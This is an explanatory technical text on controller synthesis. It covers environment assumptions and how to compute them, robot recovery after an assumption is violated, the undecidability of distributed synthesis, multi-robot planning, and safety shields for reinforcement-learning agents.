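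The robot can still do its job under this weaker assumption. It waits in the lower right until the neighbour is in the lower left, then steps into the lower middle. The neighbour can't get out until the robot has moved up, and by then it can no longer keep the robot from the upper left. The robot returns in the same way once the neighbour is in the upper right. A standard GR(1) tool should therefore produce a working controller without a fourth fixed point. But the engineer had to work out from the map when the robot is in the way, which would be much harder in a building with many robots. The new formula also doesn't require the robot to let its neighbour through, so if that matters, the engineer has to specify it separately.

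## A robot whose assumptions are missing or turn out false

For the maze, an engineer could find a better assumption by studying the map. Programs can also search for missing assumptions, but they use only the specification, so they can find assumptions that would make it realizable but can't check whether people and objects will behave that way. Meng and Kress-Gazit (2024), in *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications*, describe a robot that has no controller without assumptions, and whose assumptions fail three times while it is working.

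The robot is a Stretch, a wheeled base with an arm. In a mock factory, it has to keep a cup on the loading table when the cup is empty and on the assembly table when it is full:

GF(empty → cup on loading table) ∧ GF(¬empty → cup on assembly table)

The floor has five regions, numbered 0 to 4. Region 0 is the assembly area and region 4 the loading area. The robot has one ready-made route in each direction, and both go through region 2. A cone stands in region 3, and a stone and a tall block stand on other tables. The robot can move the block, but not the cone or the stone. No two objects may share a region, and the robot may not carry an empty cup into the assembly area or a full one into the loading area.

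With these rules alone, the specification is unrealizable. Somebody could put the cone in region 2 and leave it there, or empty the cup halfway through a delivery, when the robot is not allowed to continue and has no skill for turning back. Meng and Kress-Gazit therefore assumed that the cone and the stone never move, and that the cup becomes full only on the loading table and empty only on the assembly table.

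### Computing an assumption from the game

Meng and Kress-Gazit wrote their assumptions by hand. In *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008), Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann compute assumptions from the game that the environment would win without them.

A simplified version of the cone problem shows how. The robot is in region 4 with a full cup and has to reach region 0 through region 2. At each step, people first leave the cone where it is or carry it between regions 3 and 2. The robot then waits or, if the next region is free, moves there. Putting the cone where the robot is standing counts as a collision.

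| Position | Robot | Cone | What people can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | region 4 | region 3 | leave the cone, or move it to region 2 |
| B | region 4 | region 2 | leave the cone, or move it back to region 3 |
| C | region 2 | region 3 | leave the cone, or cause a collision |

The algorithm first treats the two players as partners and finds the positions from which they could satisfy the specification together. A, B and C qualify, but a collision doesn't. It then forbids every environment move that leads out of this set. Here the only such move is the one that causes the collision. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that this is always the smallest set of forbidden moves that keeps the game in these positions without excluding anything harmless, and that an algorithm can find it in polynomial time.

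The robot is now safe, but people can still leave the cone in region 2 forever. So the algorithm adds fairness conditions. Each one requires that if the play reaches a certain position infinitely often, the environment makes a certain move from there infinitely often. The algorithm starts with a condition for every remaining environment move, then removes conditions one at a time, as long as the robot can still win. For the cone, the only condition left is that people must sometimes move the cone back when the play is in position B. The robot waits until they do, and then goes. Requiring people to sometimes leave the cone alone in position A would not be enough, because they could move it once and never return to A.

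The algorithm tests whether a set of fair moves is sufficient by replacing the environment's choice of those moves with a random one. If a random choice is repeated forever, each possible move occurs infinitely often with probability 1, so the robot can beat every fair environment exactly when it can win the randomized game with probability 1. The test takes quadratic time for a Büchi condition.

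Chatterjee and colleagues show that finding the smallest set of fair moves is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. Removing moves from a set one at a time until no more can be removed does not guarantee the smallest set, because a quite different set might be smaller.

### Assumptions an engineer can read

The result for the cone is easy to put into words. In general, though, the result is an automaton, and Chatterjee and colleagues could not write it as an LTL formula for one of their own examples. In that example, an arbiter must answer every request with a later grant but must not grant in the step after a grant or a cancel signal, so an environment that always sends "cancel" wins.

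Assuming that "cancel" never occurs would repair the specification, but a controller could then ignore the signal altogether. Assuming GF ¬cancel is better, although it restricts the environment even when there are no requests. G(r → XF ¬cancel) restricts the environment only after a request. The slightly weaker G(r → F ¬cancel) isn't enough if the arbiter has to choose its output before it reads the inputs, because "cancel" might be low only at the moment of the request.

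Other methods propose short formulas by analysing a counterstrategy. In the 2011 method of Li, Dworkin and Seshia, the engineer supplies templates, which are formulas with blanks for variables. The program fills in the blanks in every possible way, looks for a formula that is true of the counterstrategy, and adds its negation as an assumption. In *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications*, Alur, Moarref and Topcu instead derive the formulas from the structure of the counterstrategy, so the engineer only has to pick the variables.

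Suppose that in the cone's counterstrategy, people carry the cone from region 3 to region 2 at the first step and leave it there. Let c mean that the cone is in region 2. The method then gives five candidates:

| True in every run of the counterstrategy | Negation, as a candidate assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FG c | GF ¬c: region 2 is clear again and again | still unrealizable |
| F(c ∧ X c) | G(c → X ¬c): the cone never stays in region 2 for two steps | still unrealizable |
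| F ¬c | G c: the cone is always in region 2 | contradicts the starting position |
| F c | G ¬c: the cone is never in region 2 | realizable |
| F(¬c ∧ X c) | G(¬c → X ¬c): once region 2 is clear, it stays clear | realizable |

The first two fail because people could still put the cone on top of the robot. The last two are equivalent, since the cone starts in region 3. Either is easier to read than an automaton, but much stronger than the assumption from the game, which allows people to put the cone in region 2 as long as the robot isn't there and they eventually take it away.

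If no candidate is enough, the program adds one, computes a new counterstrategy and continues, up to a depth that the user sets. Alur and colleagues tested this on a lift that had to visit three floors again and again, but could go up only when somebody had pressed a button. The environment won by never pressing one. The program generated three candidates, rejected one as inconsistent, and returned the other two as repairs. One repair assumes that somebody presses a button again and again, and the other assumes that every step without a button press is followed by a step with one. A suitable template would have produced eight candidates.

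A second test used a small version of the ARM bus specification with the assumption GF HREADY removed. The program generated five candidates from a counterstrategy with five states and recovered the missing assumption. When it searched for all repairs up to a depth of two, it analysed five counterstrategies with up to 25 states. One of the additional repairs combined GF HREADY with an unnecessary condition. Another implied that master 0 never requests the bus after the first step.

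Cavezza, Alrajeh and György (2019) address the superfluous conditions with an algorithm that computes minimal sets of assumptions. The repair that silences master 0 is a different problem. It makes the specification realizable, so by the program's standard it is as good as the right one, and only somebody who knows the bus can reject it. The lift's repairs are doubtful too, because nobody presses a button in an empty building. It would make more sense to let the lift go up without a request, but a program that only adds assumptions can't produce that repair.

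### The weakest assumption

An engineer might try to reduce the risk by choosing the weakest sufficient assumption, since it rules out the fewest behaviours. But there may be no single weakest one. An example from Chatterjee and colleagues is

(out U in₁) ∨ (¬out U in₂)

For example, a robot might have to pick one of two doors and wait there until a parcel arrives. Assuming that a parcel will come to the first door is enough to guarantee that the robot can succeed, and so is assuming that one will come to the second. Assuming only that a parcel will come to one of the two doors isn't enough, because the robot has to choose where to wait without knowing which.

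*Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* shows that a specification can have infinitely many weakest assumptions, none of which includes another. The paper compares assumptions by the runs they allow, because counting forbidden moves would make the answer depend on the choice of automaton. Its algorithm takes a parity automaton and computes one optimal assumption that the environment can enforce, in exponential time at worst. The engineer can influence which assumption it computes by listing runs that the assumption must allow.

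The method can also weaken an assumption the engineer has already made. For a sender on an unreliable network, the engineer might assume that the network never loses two packets in a row. It is enough to assume that infinitely many packets get through, and a controller built for this weaker assumption also works when the network loses three packets in a row. Even the weaker assumption is false if somebody cuts the cable.

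### What a controller does after a violation

If somebody does move the cone, the safety assumption is permanently violated, so any output from then on counts as correct, even under the strict reading of GR(1). In practice the controller may stop, as the search robot would, because it has no response to a move that the assumptions exclude. The violation can be caused by a person, a false sensor reading or, as in the maze, the controller itself.

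A broken liveness assumption is harder to detect. If the robot is waiting for people to clear region 2, no finite wait proves that they never will. To make the violation detectable, an engineer has to set a deadline, which turns the liveness assumption into a stronger safety assumption.

One remedy is to require that the number of steps at which a guarantee fails be at most k times the number at which an assumption fails, for some constant k. The arbiter that must not grant without a request relied on clients that keep up their requests until they are served. Suppose one client breaks this assumption once. A controller that carries on serving the clients in turn will still never give two grants at the same time. Another controller, just as correct under the implication, could respond by giving both grants at every step from then on. For mutual exclusion, the first controller achieves k =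 0, while no k is large enough for the second. To find the controller with the smallest k, an algorithm has to solve a game whose moves carry numerical weights, not just one that is won or lost.

If violations of the assumptions are rare, a controller may be able to avoid damage altogether. For example, a robot in a long corridor has to keep away from a person. The specification assumes that the person comes at most one metre closer per step, after which the robot can back away by up to two metres, so a distance of two metres is enough. If the person occasionally covers three metres in one step, a robot that was four metres away still has one metre to spare and can back off to three. After one normal step, it can be four metres away again. From five metres, it can withstand two of these longer steps in a row.

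A standard tool won't necessarily choose the longer distance. An engineer can change that by adding a counter to the specification. Each violation lowers the counter by one, and a fixed number of steps without a violation resets it. The new assumption is that the counter never falls below zero. The specification is still GR(1), so the usual algorithm can solve it, although the counter multiplies the number of positions. The engineer also has to specify how bad a single violation can be, because no distance protects the robot if a person might cover the whole corridor in one step.

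Wong, Ehlers and Kress-Gazit (2014), in *Correct High-level Robot Behavior in Environments with Unexpected Events*, build recovery into the controller. Wherever possible, they add transitions that let the robot continue towards its goals after the environment violates an assumption. For users who don't know what to assume, they also provide a method that starts with a set of candidate assumptions and updates it whenever the robot observes something that contradicts one.

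Meng and Kress-Gazit say this method needs the user's help when the updated specification is unrealizable. For example, if the cone blocked the only route, the user would have to add the assumption that it repeatedly moves away. The robot would then wait for it to move, but the new assumption could also be false.

### Finding a new route while the robot waits

Meng and Kress-Gazit give the robot new skills instead. Their program works in four stages:

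1. At every step, a monitor compares the previous inputs, the robot's current action and the new inputs with each safety assumption.
2. If the step violates an assumption G ψ, the program replaces it with G(ψ ∨ o), where o describes exactly the step that the monitor has observed.
3. The program makes the current situation the new starting point, puts the goal that the robot was pursuing first, and runs the synthesis again.
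4. If the specification has become unrealizable, the program looks for new skills by randomly changing where existing ones start or end. A motion planner then tries to turn each suggestion into a real movement.

They tried it on the Stretch with three violations in a single run:

| What happened | Why the old skills were not enough | New skills | Time to find them | New synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
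| The stone moved to another table | The robot had to clear the block out of the way first, and the stone now stood where the block should go | Put the block where the stone had been | 16 s | 1.1 s |
| The cup became empty in region 2, on its way to assembly | The robot could not continue with an empty cup, and no skill started in region 2 | Return to the loading area through region 1 | 10.7 s | 1.4 s |
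| The cone moved to region 2 | Both routes passed through region 2 | Go through region 1 on the way to assembly and region 3 on the way back | 95 s | 2.6 s |

Relaxing the assumption took at most half a second each time. The search for skills is random, so its results vary between runs. For the second violation, one run produced two skills when one was enough, and another found the single skill but took 38 seconds.

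The demonstration used one robot and three prepared events, so it doesn't show how often recovery succeeds. The conditions were also favourable, because a motion-capture system tracked every object and a person reported the cup's state through a keyboard. A pause of a minute and a half is acceptable for a robot carrying cups but would be too long for a car in traffic.

The relaxed assumption is also narrow. It allows the cone to move from region 3 to region 2 only when everything else is as it was the first time, including the current action and the positions of the robot and the cup. If somebody moves the cone the same way while the cup is on a table, the monitor will report a new violation and the robot will have to stop again. An engineer would probably conclude from the first event that people sometimes move cones, but the program doesn't generalize like this.

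Meng and Kress-Gazit name two kinds of violation their program cannot recover from. New skills don't help if the software that carries them out is unreliable. They also come too late if the violation itself breaks a safety rule, as when somebody pushes an obstacle into the region where the robot is. This did not happen in the demonstration, where the robot was still in region 4 when the cone moved to region 2.

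The search for skills takes most of the time. *INPROVF* therefore has a language model propose the repairs and formal methods check them, much as GPT-5.5 and the model checker divided the work in the competition experiments. Its tests covered 12 violations across different workspaces, tasks and numbers of states.

### Assumptions that fail early enough

A warning is useful only if the robot still has time to act on it. *Introspective Environment Modeling* (Seshia, 2019) proposes making this a condition when computing the assumptions. Each assumption should be as weak as possible but quick for the system to check during operation. If an assumption fails, it should fail well before the guarantee does, so that the system can switch to a safer mode with more modest requirements.

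In Seshia's example, a driverless car travels at 20 m/s past a line of slow cars in the next lane, any of which might pull out. At design time nobody knows how many cars there will be or what they will do. Seshia therefore restricts the safety requirement to objects the sensors can detect and the next two seconds. With a braking distance of 40 metres, only the nearest two cars matter. The assumption is that the first moves sideways at less than 1 m/s and the second at less than 0.5 m/s. The driverless car can measure both speeds and repeat the check every few milliseconds.

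Seshia derived these limits by hand and calls the process tedious. It is also easy to get wrong. The example allows two seconds for the car to stop within 40 metres, but stopping in that distance from 20 m/s at constant deceleration takes four seconds, so the limit for the second car should probably be lower. These difficulties support computing such assumptions automatically, together with the controller.

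Seshia and others had done so earlier for a car that shares control with a human driver. On a road divided into squares, car A has to keep car B in sight, and it can see at most two squares ahead. A third car can cut in and, within two steps, block both A's view of B and its path. No controller can prevent this, so the synthesized one hands control to the driver when its assumption fails. The assumption must fail early enough for the driver to react.

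*Assumption Generation for CPS with Machine Learning Components* applies a similar approach to neural networks that interpret sensor data. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment.) The method analyses the rest of the system and computes the weakest assumption about the network's outputs that keeps the whole system safe. Engineers can use this assumption to train and test the network, and a monitor can check it while the system runs. The case study is an aircraft.

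## Two controllers that see different inputs

The maze robot always saw where its neighbour was, and every controller before it saw all the inputs in its specification. In a fleet, each machine usually sees only what its own sensors detect, though what it should do may depend on what another machine has seen. In *Distributed reactive systems are hard to synthesize*, Pnueli and Rosner (1990) asked whether an algorithm can build several controllers that together satisfy one formula. They proved that no algorithm can do this for every specification and every arrangement of controllers.

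The smallest hard case has two controllers, which the literature on distributed synthesis calls processes. The environment sends input a to process 1 and input b to process 2. Process 1 sets output c, process 2 sets output d, and neither receives the other's input or output. The specification is one formula over all four variables.

### Where the game breaks down

Suppose each process is a robot with a button and a lamp, and the lamps must differ exactly when somebody is pressing both buttons:

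G((a ∧ b) ↔ (c ↔ ¬d))

A single controller that sees both buttons can do this easily, but two robots that each see only their own button fail at the first step. If nobody presses a button, the lamps have to match. If somebody presses only the first button, the lamps still have to match, and the second robot's input hasn't changed, so the first robot can't let its button affect its lamp. The same holds for the second robot. When somebody presses both buttons, the lamps therefore still match, although they should differ.

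Each robot's strategy can use only what that robot has seen, whereas a strategy in the earlier games could use everything that had happened. The robot must therefore give the same output after any two histories that look the same to it. This links the outcomes of different runs, which can be analyzed separately in an ordinary game.

The environment has no winning strategy either. The robots could defeat any fixed environment strategy if the first kept its lamp off and the second followed a script worked out in advance for that strategy. So the specification is unrealizable, but an engineer has no counterstrategy to study to find out why.

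### Forcing two processes to compute

In *Uniform Distributed Synthesis*, Finkbeiner and Schewe prove undecidability using a Turing machine, the standard model of a computer with an unlimited tape. A configuration consists of the machine's tape contents, head position and internal state at one moment. Their specification requires each process, after a start signal, to write out configurations one symbol at a time, beginning with two fixed configurations, C1 and C2. It also requires that if one process is writing the successor of the configuration the other is writing, the next configurations they write must be related in the same way.

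Suppose the environment starts process 1 one configuration ahead of process 2.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process 1 | C1 | C2 | must be C3 | must be C4 |
| Process 2 | waits | C1 | C2 | C3 |

In period 2, process 1 writes the successor of what process 2 writes, so the rule applies to period 3. There process 2 writes C2, and process 1 has to write C3. Process 1 can't tell when process 2 started, so its third configuration must be C3 in every run. With the roles swapped, the same argument applies to process 2. That settles what process 2 writes in period 4, so process 1 has to write C4 there, and so on forever. (The table assumes configurations of equal length. They can grow as the machine uses more tape, and the proof adjusts the delay accordingly.)

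The specification also requires both processes to output the halting state again and again. Finite-state processes can satisfy the whole specification if and only if the Turing machine halts. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary Turing machine halts, so none can decide whether an arbitrary specification of this kind is realizable.

The hardness proof for a single controller used a similar idea, but its formula had to match memory cells by their n-bit addresses, which limited the memory to 2ⁿ cells. Here the second process supplies the previous configuration at the right moment, so the formula only has to compare symbols written at about the same time, and the tape can have any length. *Distributed Synthesis for LTL Fragments* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2013) shows that the problem is undecidable even for formulas with a single F and no nested X operators.

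### One controller with hidden inputs

A single controller that sees only part of the state is much easier to synthesize. Suppose a robot is looking for a parcel behind one of three doors. It can remember which doors are still possible, at first {1, 2, 3} and then, if it finds nothing behind door 1, {2, 3}. Each move has to be safe for every possibility in the set. Finkbeiner describes John Reif's general construction, which turns a game with hidden information into an ordinary game whose positions are sets of possible positions in the original. A game with m positions has 2ᵐ − 1 non-empty sets of positions, so the controller may need exponentially many states.

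LTL synthesis remains 2EXPTIME-complete when some inputs are hidden from the controller. An algorithm can avoid adding a third exponential by hiding those inputs before it makes the automaton deterministic, while the automaton still has only about 2ⁿ states for a formula of length n. Making the automaton deterministic already requires tracking sets of states, and the same step can handle the hidden inputs.

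With two processes, a set of possible positions isn't enough, because the best output for process 1 depends on what process 2 will do. What process 2 does depends on what is possible given its own inputs, including which inputs process 1 may have received, and so on without end.

### Chains, rings and information forks

In a chain, or pipeline, only the first process receives input from the environment, and each process sends signals to the next. Each process can compute every signal that later processes receive. An algorithm can therefore eliminate the processes one at a time, starting with the first, which has the most information.

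Each elimination can add an exponential, and Finkbeiner and Schewe's algorithm takes n-fold exponential time for n processes. For four processes and a formula of length 2, the fourfold exponential is 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, a number with almost 20,000 digits. No fixed number of exponentials is enough for chains of every length.

Finkbeiner and Schewe also showed that LTL synthesis is decidable for exactly those architectures (arrangements of processes and the signals between them) that have no information fork. An architecture has an information fork if two processes receive information from the environment, directly or through other processes, and neither can compute everything the other received. A program can check for forks in time proportional to n²v, for n processes and v variables.

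Small changes can create or remove a fork. Sending the input *a* to both processes in the original example removes it, because process 2 then knows everything that process 1 knows. Writing one of the two processes by hand also removes it. A two-way ring of the environment and four processes has no fork, but adding a fifth process creates one. Letting the two original processes read each other's outputs doesn't help in general, because the specification can require them to encrypt those outputs with keys that only the environment and the sender know.

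Fleets often run the same software on every robot, which can make synthesis harder. *Symmetric Synthesis* (2017) shows that if the processes have to be identical, synthesis can be undecidable even without an information fork.

### When messages get lost

Encryption blocks communication only because the specification may constrain the messages the processes send each other. If it constrains only the external inputs and outputs, the processes can use their channels to share information, and synthesis becomes decidable for more architectures.

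In *Distributed LTL Synthesis under Arbitrary Message Adversaries*, Bollig, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when these channels are unreliable. In each round, two processes send each other everything they have seen so far, and at least one of the two messages always arrives. The problem is still undecidable, even for safety formulas. They proved this in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

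The problem is hard because a process that receives a message gets no information about whether its own message arrived. Each round has three possible outcomes, so there are 3ʳ possible delivery records after r rounds. These records form a chain in which any two neighbours give one of the processes the same inputs. If the formula requires the processes to agree in every run, agreement carries over from each record to the next, so all 3ʳ runs must agree. The proof represents a number c by marking a fraction 3⁻ᶜ of the records. It uses this to simulate a machine with two unlimited counters, which is as powerful as a Turing machine.

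Bollig and colleagues also show that, for any pattern of message loss that a finite automaton can describe, synthesis is decidable if and only if the processes can repeatedly reach consensus, or agree on a common value, within a bounded number of rounds. If both processes immediately learn which messages arrived, limiting the number of consecutive rounds in which no message arrives is enough to make synthesis decidable. Reliable acknowledgements can therefore make an undecidable problem decidable for two robots with an unreliable radio link.

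### Small machines and contracts

Even when an architecture is undecidable, a program can still find controllers for many specifications. It can also check a proposed pair of controllers, because two finite machines running together form one finite machine.

Bounded synthesis therefore still applies, with a size limit and a separate transition table for each process. In *SMT-Based Synthesis of Distributed Systems*, Finkbeiner and Schewe found that the constraint problem was generally out of reach for the solvers of the time, but became tractable once they fixed an upper bound on size. The arbiter with two clients is an easy case. If each client has its own process that sees only that client's request, a pair of two-state machines with a common clock can give grants at alternate steps without exchanging messages.

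If a specification is unrealizable, though, the search may never end, because there may be no counterstrategy, as in the lamp example. A program can instead compare several runs that look the same to one process, as in the argument about the lamps. This can prove some specifications unrealizable, but no method works for every unrealizable specification.

Contracts divide the problem between the components. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Contract-Based Distributed Synthesis in Two-Objective Parity Games*, consider two robots that collect material from the same cell of a factory and take it to different places. If robot 2 stays in that cell forever, robot 1 can't do its job, so their program adds a requirement that robot 2 keep leaving the cell. Solving robot 2's game may then create new requirements for robot 1, and the process repeats until the two robots' requirements are compatible.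 If the robots can succeed together, the program finds a contract in time polynomial in the size of the game.

In the finished contract, robot i has to satisfy

Gᵢ ∧ (Aᵢ → Φᵢ)

where Φᵢ is its own task, Aᵢ is what it assumes about the other robot, and Gᵢ is what it owes the other robot. Gᵢ doesn't depend on Aᵢ. If each robot only had to do its duty while the other did the same, both could stand still without breaking the contract. The program returns a template with many permitted strategies for each robot, so either can change its route without asking the other.

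Anand and colleagues assume that both robots see the whole game, which avoids the information fork. For processes with separate inputs, Damm and Finkbeiner's *Automatic Compositional Synthesis of Distributed Systems* presents a method for synthesizing one process at a time. The method requires a specification that admits dominant strategies, which do at least as well as any alternative but may not always win.

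Another option is to synthesize one controller centrally and install a copy on every robot, where it controls only that robot's motors. This works if all robots reliably share their sensor readings in time, because they all have the same information and an algorithm can treat them as a single process. But the model must then include the whole team.

### A team of 12 robots

*UMBRELLA* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses central planning for robots that work with moving targets. In one wildlife-monitoring example, drones and ground robots have to patrol a region, observe and then film antelopes, and arrest any poacher they detect. The planner splits each LTL task into ordered subtasks, predicts where the targets will go, and searches for a good assignment of robots to subtasks. It replans when new tasks or observations arrive.

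One set of plans covers 12 robots tracking four moving targets over 12 tasks. The method reduced average task completion time by 23 percent and its variance by 71 percent compared with planning as if the targets stood still. Zhao and colleagues also ran the method on four real robots with two moving targets.

Planning for a team of this size is consistent with the theory because the planner solves an easier problem. It pools all observations and assumes that the targets' movements don't depend on what the robots do. It searches assignments of subtasks rather than all the joint states of the team, and it doesn't produce a strategy that wins against every possible behaviour of the targets.

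A team's joint states quickly become too numerous to list. In *Correct-by-Design Control Synthesis of Stochastic Multi-agent Systems* (2025), four robots deliver packages. Two variables describe each robot, and each variable has 1,200 cells, so there are 1,200⁸, or about 4.3 × 10²⁴, joint starting states. The method builds a separate grid for each variable, which takes 9,600 cells in total. It computes a lower bound on the probability that the team completes its task, which is a weaker guarantee than a proof covering every run.

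Tumova and colleagues call scalability the main challenge for teams of robots. Centralized methods can coordinate the robots precisely but need a lot of computation and communication, while decentralized methods make it much harder to preserve a formal guarantee.

A fleet with a dispatcher may have a better structure for synthesis. *Distributed synthesis for acyclic architectures* (2014) uses a model in which processes exchange information whenever they synchronize. In this model, synthesis for one server whose clients don't communicate with each other takes singly exponential time if each requirement concerns a single process. All the clients can receive inputs from the environment, which a pipeline doesn't allow.

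### What safety alone makes possible

Some safety specifications remain decidable despite an information fork. The simplest have the form G P, where P compares only values at the same step, as in the lamp example. Memory doesn't help, so each process needs only a table that gives an output for every current input. A robot with one button and one lamp has four possible tables, and a program can rule out the lamp specification by checking all 16 pairs of tables. The tables grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so a process with ten needs 1,024 entries.

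Chatterjee and colleagues extend this to LTL without X. If the assumptions are safety conditions and each guarantee is a safety, reachability or liveness condition, the problem is decidable for every architecture and NEXPTIME-complete. (NEXPTIME contains the problems whose solutions a program can check in singly exponential time.) This fragment can express the rule that two robots must never enter a crossing together, but not the rules the search robot needed for moving through doors, because those compare one step with the next.

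A formula can express such rules with one G and non-nested X operators. For these formulas, the problem is decidable in exponential space if the processes receive separate inputs, as in Pnueli and Rosner's original example. Adding a third process that sees both inputs makes the problem undecidable again. Requiring the robots to also reach a goal needs an F operator, and with both F and X, the problem is undecidable for any architecture with an information fork.

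## A learning agent supervised by a synthesized shield

Restricting a specification to safety also lets engineers supervise a controller that nobody has synthesized or verified, such as a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. An agent trained this way tries actions, receives a reward after each one, and learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns as much reward as possible. The engineer doesn't have to know in advance which behaviour is best. But the agent learns which actions are dangerous by taking them, and a policy with a high average reward may still cause an occasional accident.

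A shield is a small synthesized machine that checks each action and replaces any that could lead to a violation of a safety formula. The formula only has to cover the few things that must never happen.

### From traffic lights to a water tank

In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) introduced shields for hardware designs that are too complex to verify. Synthesizing such a design from scratch would require a complete specification, which they say can be as hard to write as the design itself. In their example, a controller for the traffic lights where a farm road crosses a highway may use many sensors and elaborate rules to keep traffic moving. The shield enforces only three properties: the two roads never have green at once, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and the lights never change from green on one road to green on the other without a step in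 which both are red.

A shield that kept both lights red forever would satisfy all three. Bloem and colleagues therefore also require minimum interference, meaning the shield changes an output only when it has to, and as little as possible. For the traffic light, their tool produced a suitable shield in a fraction of a second, and the finished circuit had 41 gates.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, adapted the idea to learning agents. One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent opens and closes the inlet valve and has to learn how to save energy, because nobody knows exactly how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and to protect the valve, each new setting has to last at least three seconds:

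G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100) ∧ G((open ∧ X closed) → (XX closed ∧ XXX closed)) ∧ G((closed ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))

The construction has four steps:

1. A program translates the formula into an automaton, which here has to remember the valve's setting and how long ago it changed.
2. The engineer supplies a coarse model of the environment. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open and flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second at all times. The level therefore rises by 0 to 2 litres per second with the valve open and falls by 0 to 1 with it closed. The model doesn't mention the heater.
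3. The program combines the automaton and the model into a game, in which the environment picks the change in level and the agent picks the valve's setting. It then computes the winning region.
4. The shield allows an action if every next state that the model considers possible is in the winning region.

If the level has to stay between 1 and 99 litres, the winning region is small enough to work out by hand:

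| Valve | Time since it changed | Levels in the winning region |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 1 s | 1 to 95 |
| Open | 2 s | 1 to 97 |
| Open | 3 s or more | 1 to 99 |
| Closed | 1 s | 3 to 99 |
| Closed | 2 s | 2 to 99 |
| Closed | 3 s or more | 1 to 99 |

For example, a valve that opened one second ago has to stay open for two more, which can add 4 litres, so the level may be at most 95.

Suppose the valve has been closed for ten seconds, the tank holds 95 litres, and the agent chooses to open the valve. After one second the level would be at most 97 litres, which is safe, but the valve would have to stay open for two more seconds, and the level could reach 101. The shield therefore keeps the valve closed. In general, it allows opening only at 93 litres or less and closing only at 4 or more, the limits Alshiekh and colleagues report. Their game has 602 states, and all but a few are winning.

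The shield requires no information about how the agent chooses actions. From every state in the winning region, at least one action keeps the play inside it, whatever the environment does. If every step stays inside, the whole run is safe, even if the agent acts at random. The computation needed for synthesis depends on the formula and the coarse model, so a network with a billion parameters is no harder to shield than a table with ten entries.

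Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that, given the model, the shield never blocks an action needlessly. If it blocks an action, then in at least one environment that fits the model and everything observed so far, taking that action creates some risk of a violation that no later choice can remove.

### Offering safe actions or correcting a bad one

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of the safe actions to choose from. At 95 litres with the valve closed, the list contains only "closed". A post-posed shield lets the agent choose any action, then substitutes a safe one if the choice is unsafe. The agent needs no information about a post-posed shield, which also works with a finished policy that can't take a list as input.

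When a post-posed shield replaces an action during training, the designer must decide what reward to assign to the action the agent chose. A penalty teaches the agent to avoid such actions, though not reliably. If the agent instead receives the reward for the substitute, it has no reason to avoid them, and its final policy may keep proposing them. Either way, the shield has to stay in place after training.

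Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent submit several ranked actions. The shield carries out the first safe one, and the agent can learn about all the rejected ones in the same step.

The agent may also need to see the shield's state. With the tank at 50 litres and the valve open, the shield rejects "close" if the valve opened a second ago but allows it two seconds later. An agent that sees only the water level and the valve can't tell these two situations apart, so the same action seems to have different effects. If the agent also sees the shield's state, the shield and environment together form an ordinary learning problem, and the usual proofs that learning converges still apply.

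### Four kinds of test

| Task | Safety rules | Time to synthesize the shield | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot visits coloured regions in order on a 9 × 9 grid | No crashes, and no more than two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 s | No violations with the shield |
| The same on a 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent | No crashes | 0.6 s | No violations with the shield |
| A car learns to drive clockwise round a block | No crashes into walls | 2 s | The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, and the shielded one never crashed |
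| The Atari submarine game Seaquest | Surface before the oxygen runs out, but not early without a rescued diver | Not reported | No violations with the shield, and learning performance was unchanged |
| The water tank | As above | Under 1 s | Agents with and without a shield found the best policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner |

Although a shield restricts what the agent can try, it never slowed learning in these tests and usually helped, probably because the agent wasted less time on actions that end in a crash. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar effect in a grid where an adversary tries to catch the agent. The shield handled evasion, so the agent could concentrate on reaching its goal, which it quickly learned to do.

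How the agent learned from corrections also mattered. On the larger grid, the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the shortest route, while the others settled on a worse one.

These tests favoured the shield, however. Its model of the environment was exact in both grids, and in Seaquest it took the depth, oxygen level and number of divers directly from the game's simulator, while the agent had to learn from images of the screen.

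### Why waiting is never the wrong step

None of these shields can make an agent complete a task. Suppose the robot must also visit a charging station again and again, written GF c. Waiting one more step never leaves the winning region, because the robot can still go later. A shield that blocks only steps out of the winning region will therefore let the robot wait forever.

For safety, a shield can permit every winning strategy, because they all follow the same rule of staying inside the winning region. No such rule exists for liveness. If the agent must eventually visit a target, it can wait ten steps or a million before going and still win. A shield that permits all these strategies, based only on the steps taken so far, also permits waiting forever. A deadline would prevent this, but it would also rule out every strategy that reaches the target later.

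*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that steers the agent more strongly over time. The program first solves the game and marks three kinds of action: those the agent must never take, those it may take only finitely often, and groups of actions that make progress. If the agent keeps returning to a state where it could make progress, it must repeatedly take an action from the corresponding group.

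Learned policies often assign a probability to each action, and the shield adjusts these probabilities. It sets the probability of forbidden actions to zero. It also counts how many times the agent has passed up an opportunity to make progress, multiplies the count by a number γ, and adds the result to the probability of progress actions. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1 and drops any action whose probability is at or below a threshold.

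For example, suppose a robot goes to the charger with probability 0.1 and otherwise waits, with γ = 0.1 and a threshold of 0.05. After ten missed opportunities, the weight for going is 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 and the weight for waiting is still 0.9, so the robot goes with probability 1.1/2 = 55 percent. After 170 missed opportunities, the probability of waiting has fallen to 0.9/18 = 5 percent, and the shield removes that option. The robot therefore has to go eventually, even though the shield has no fixed deadline.

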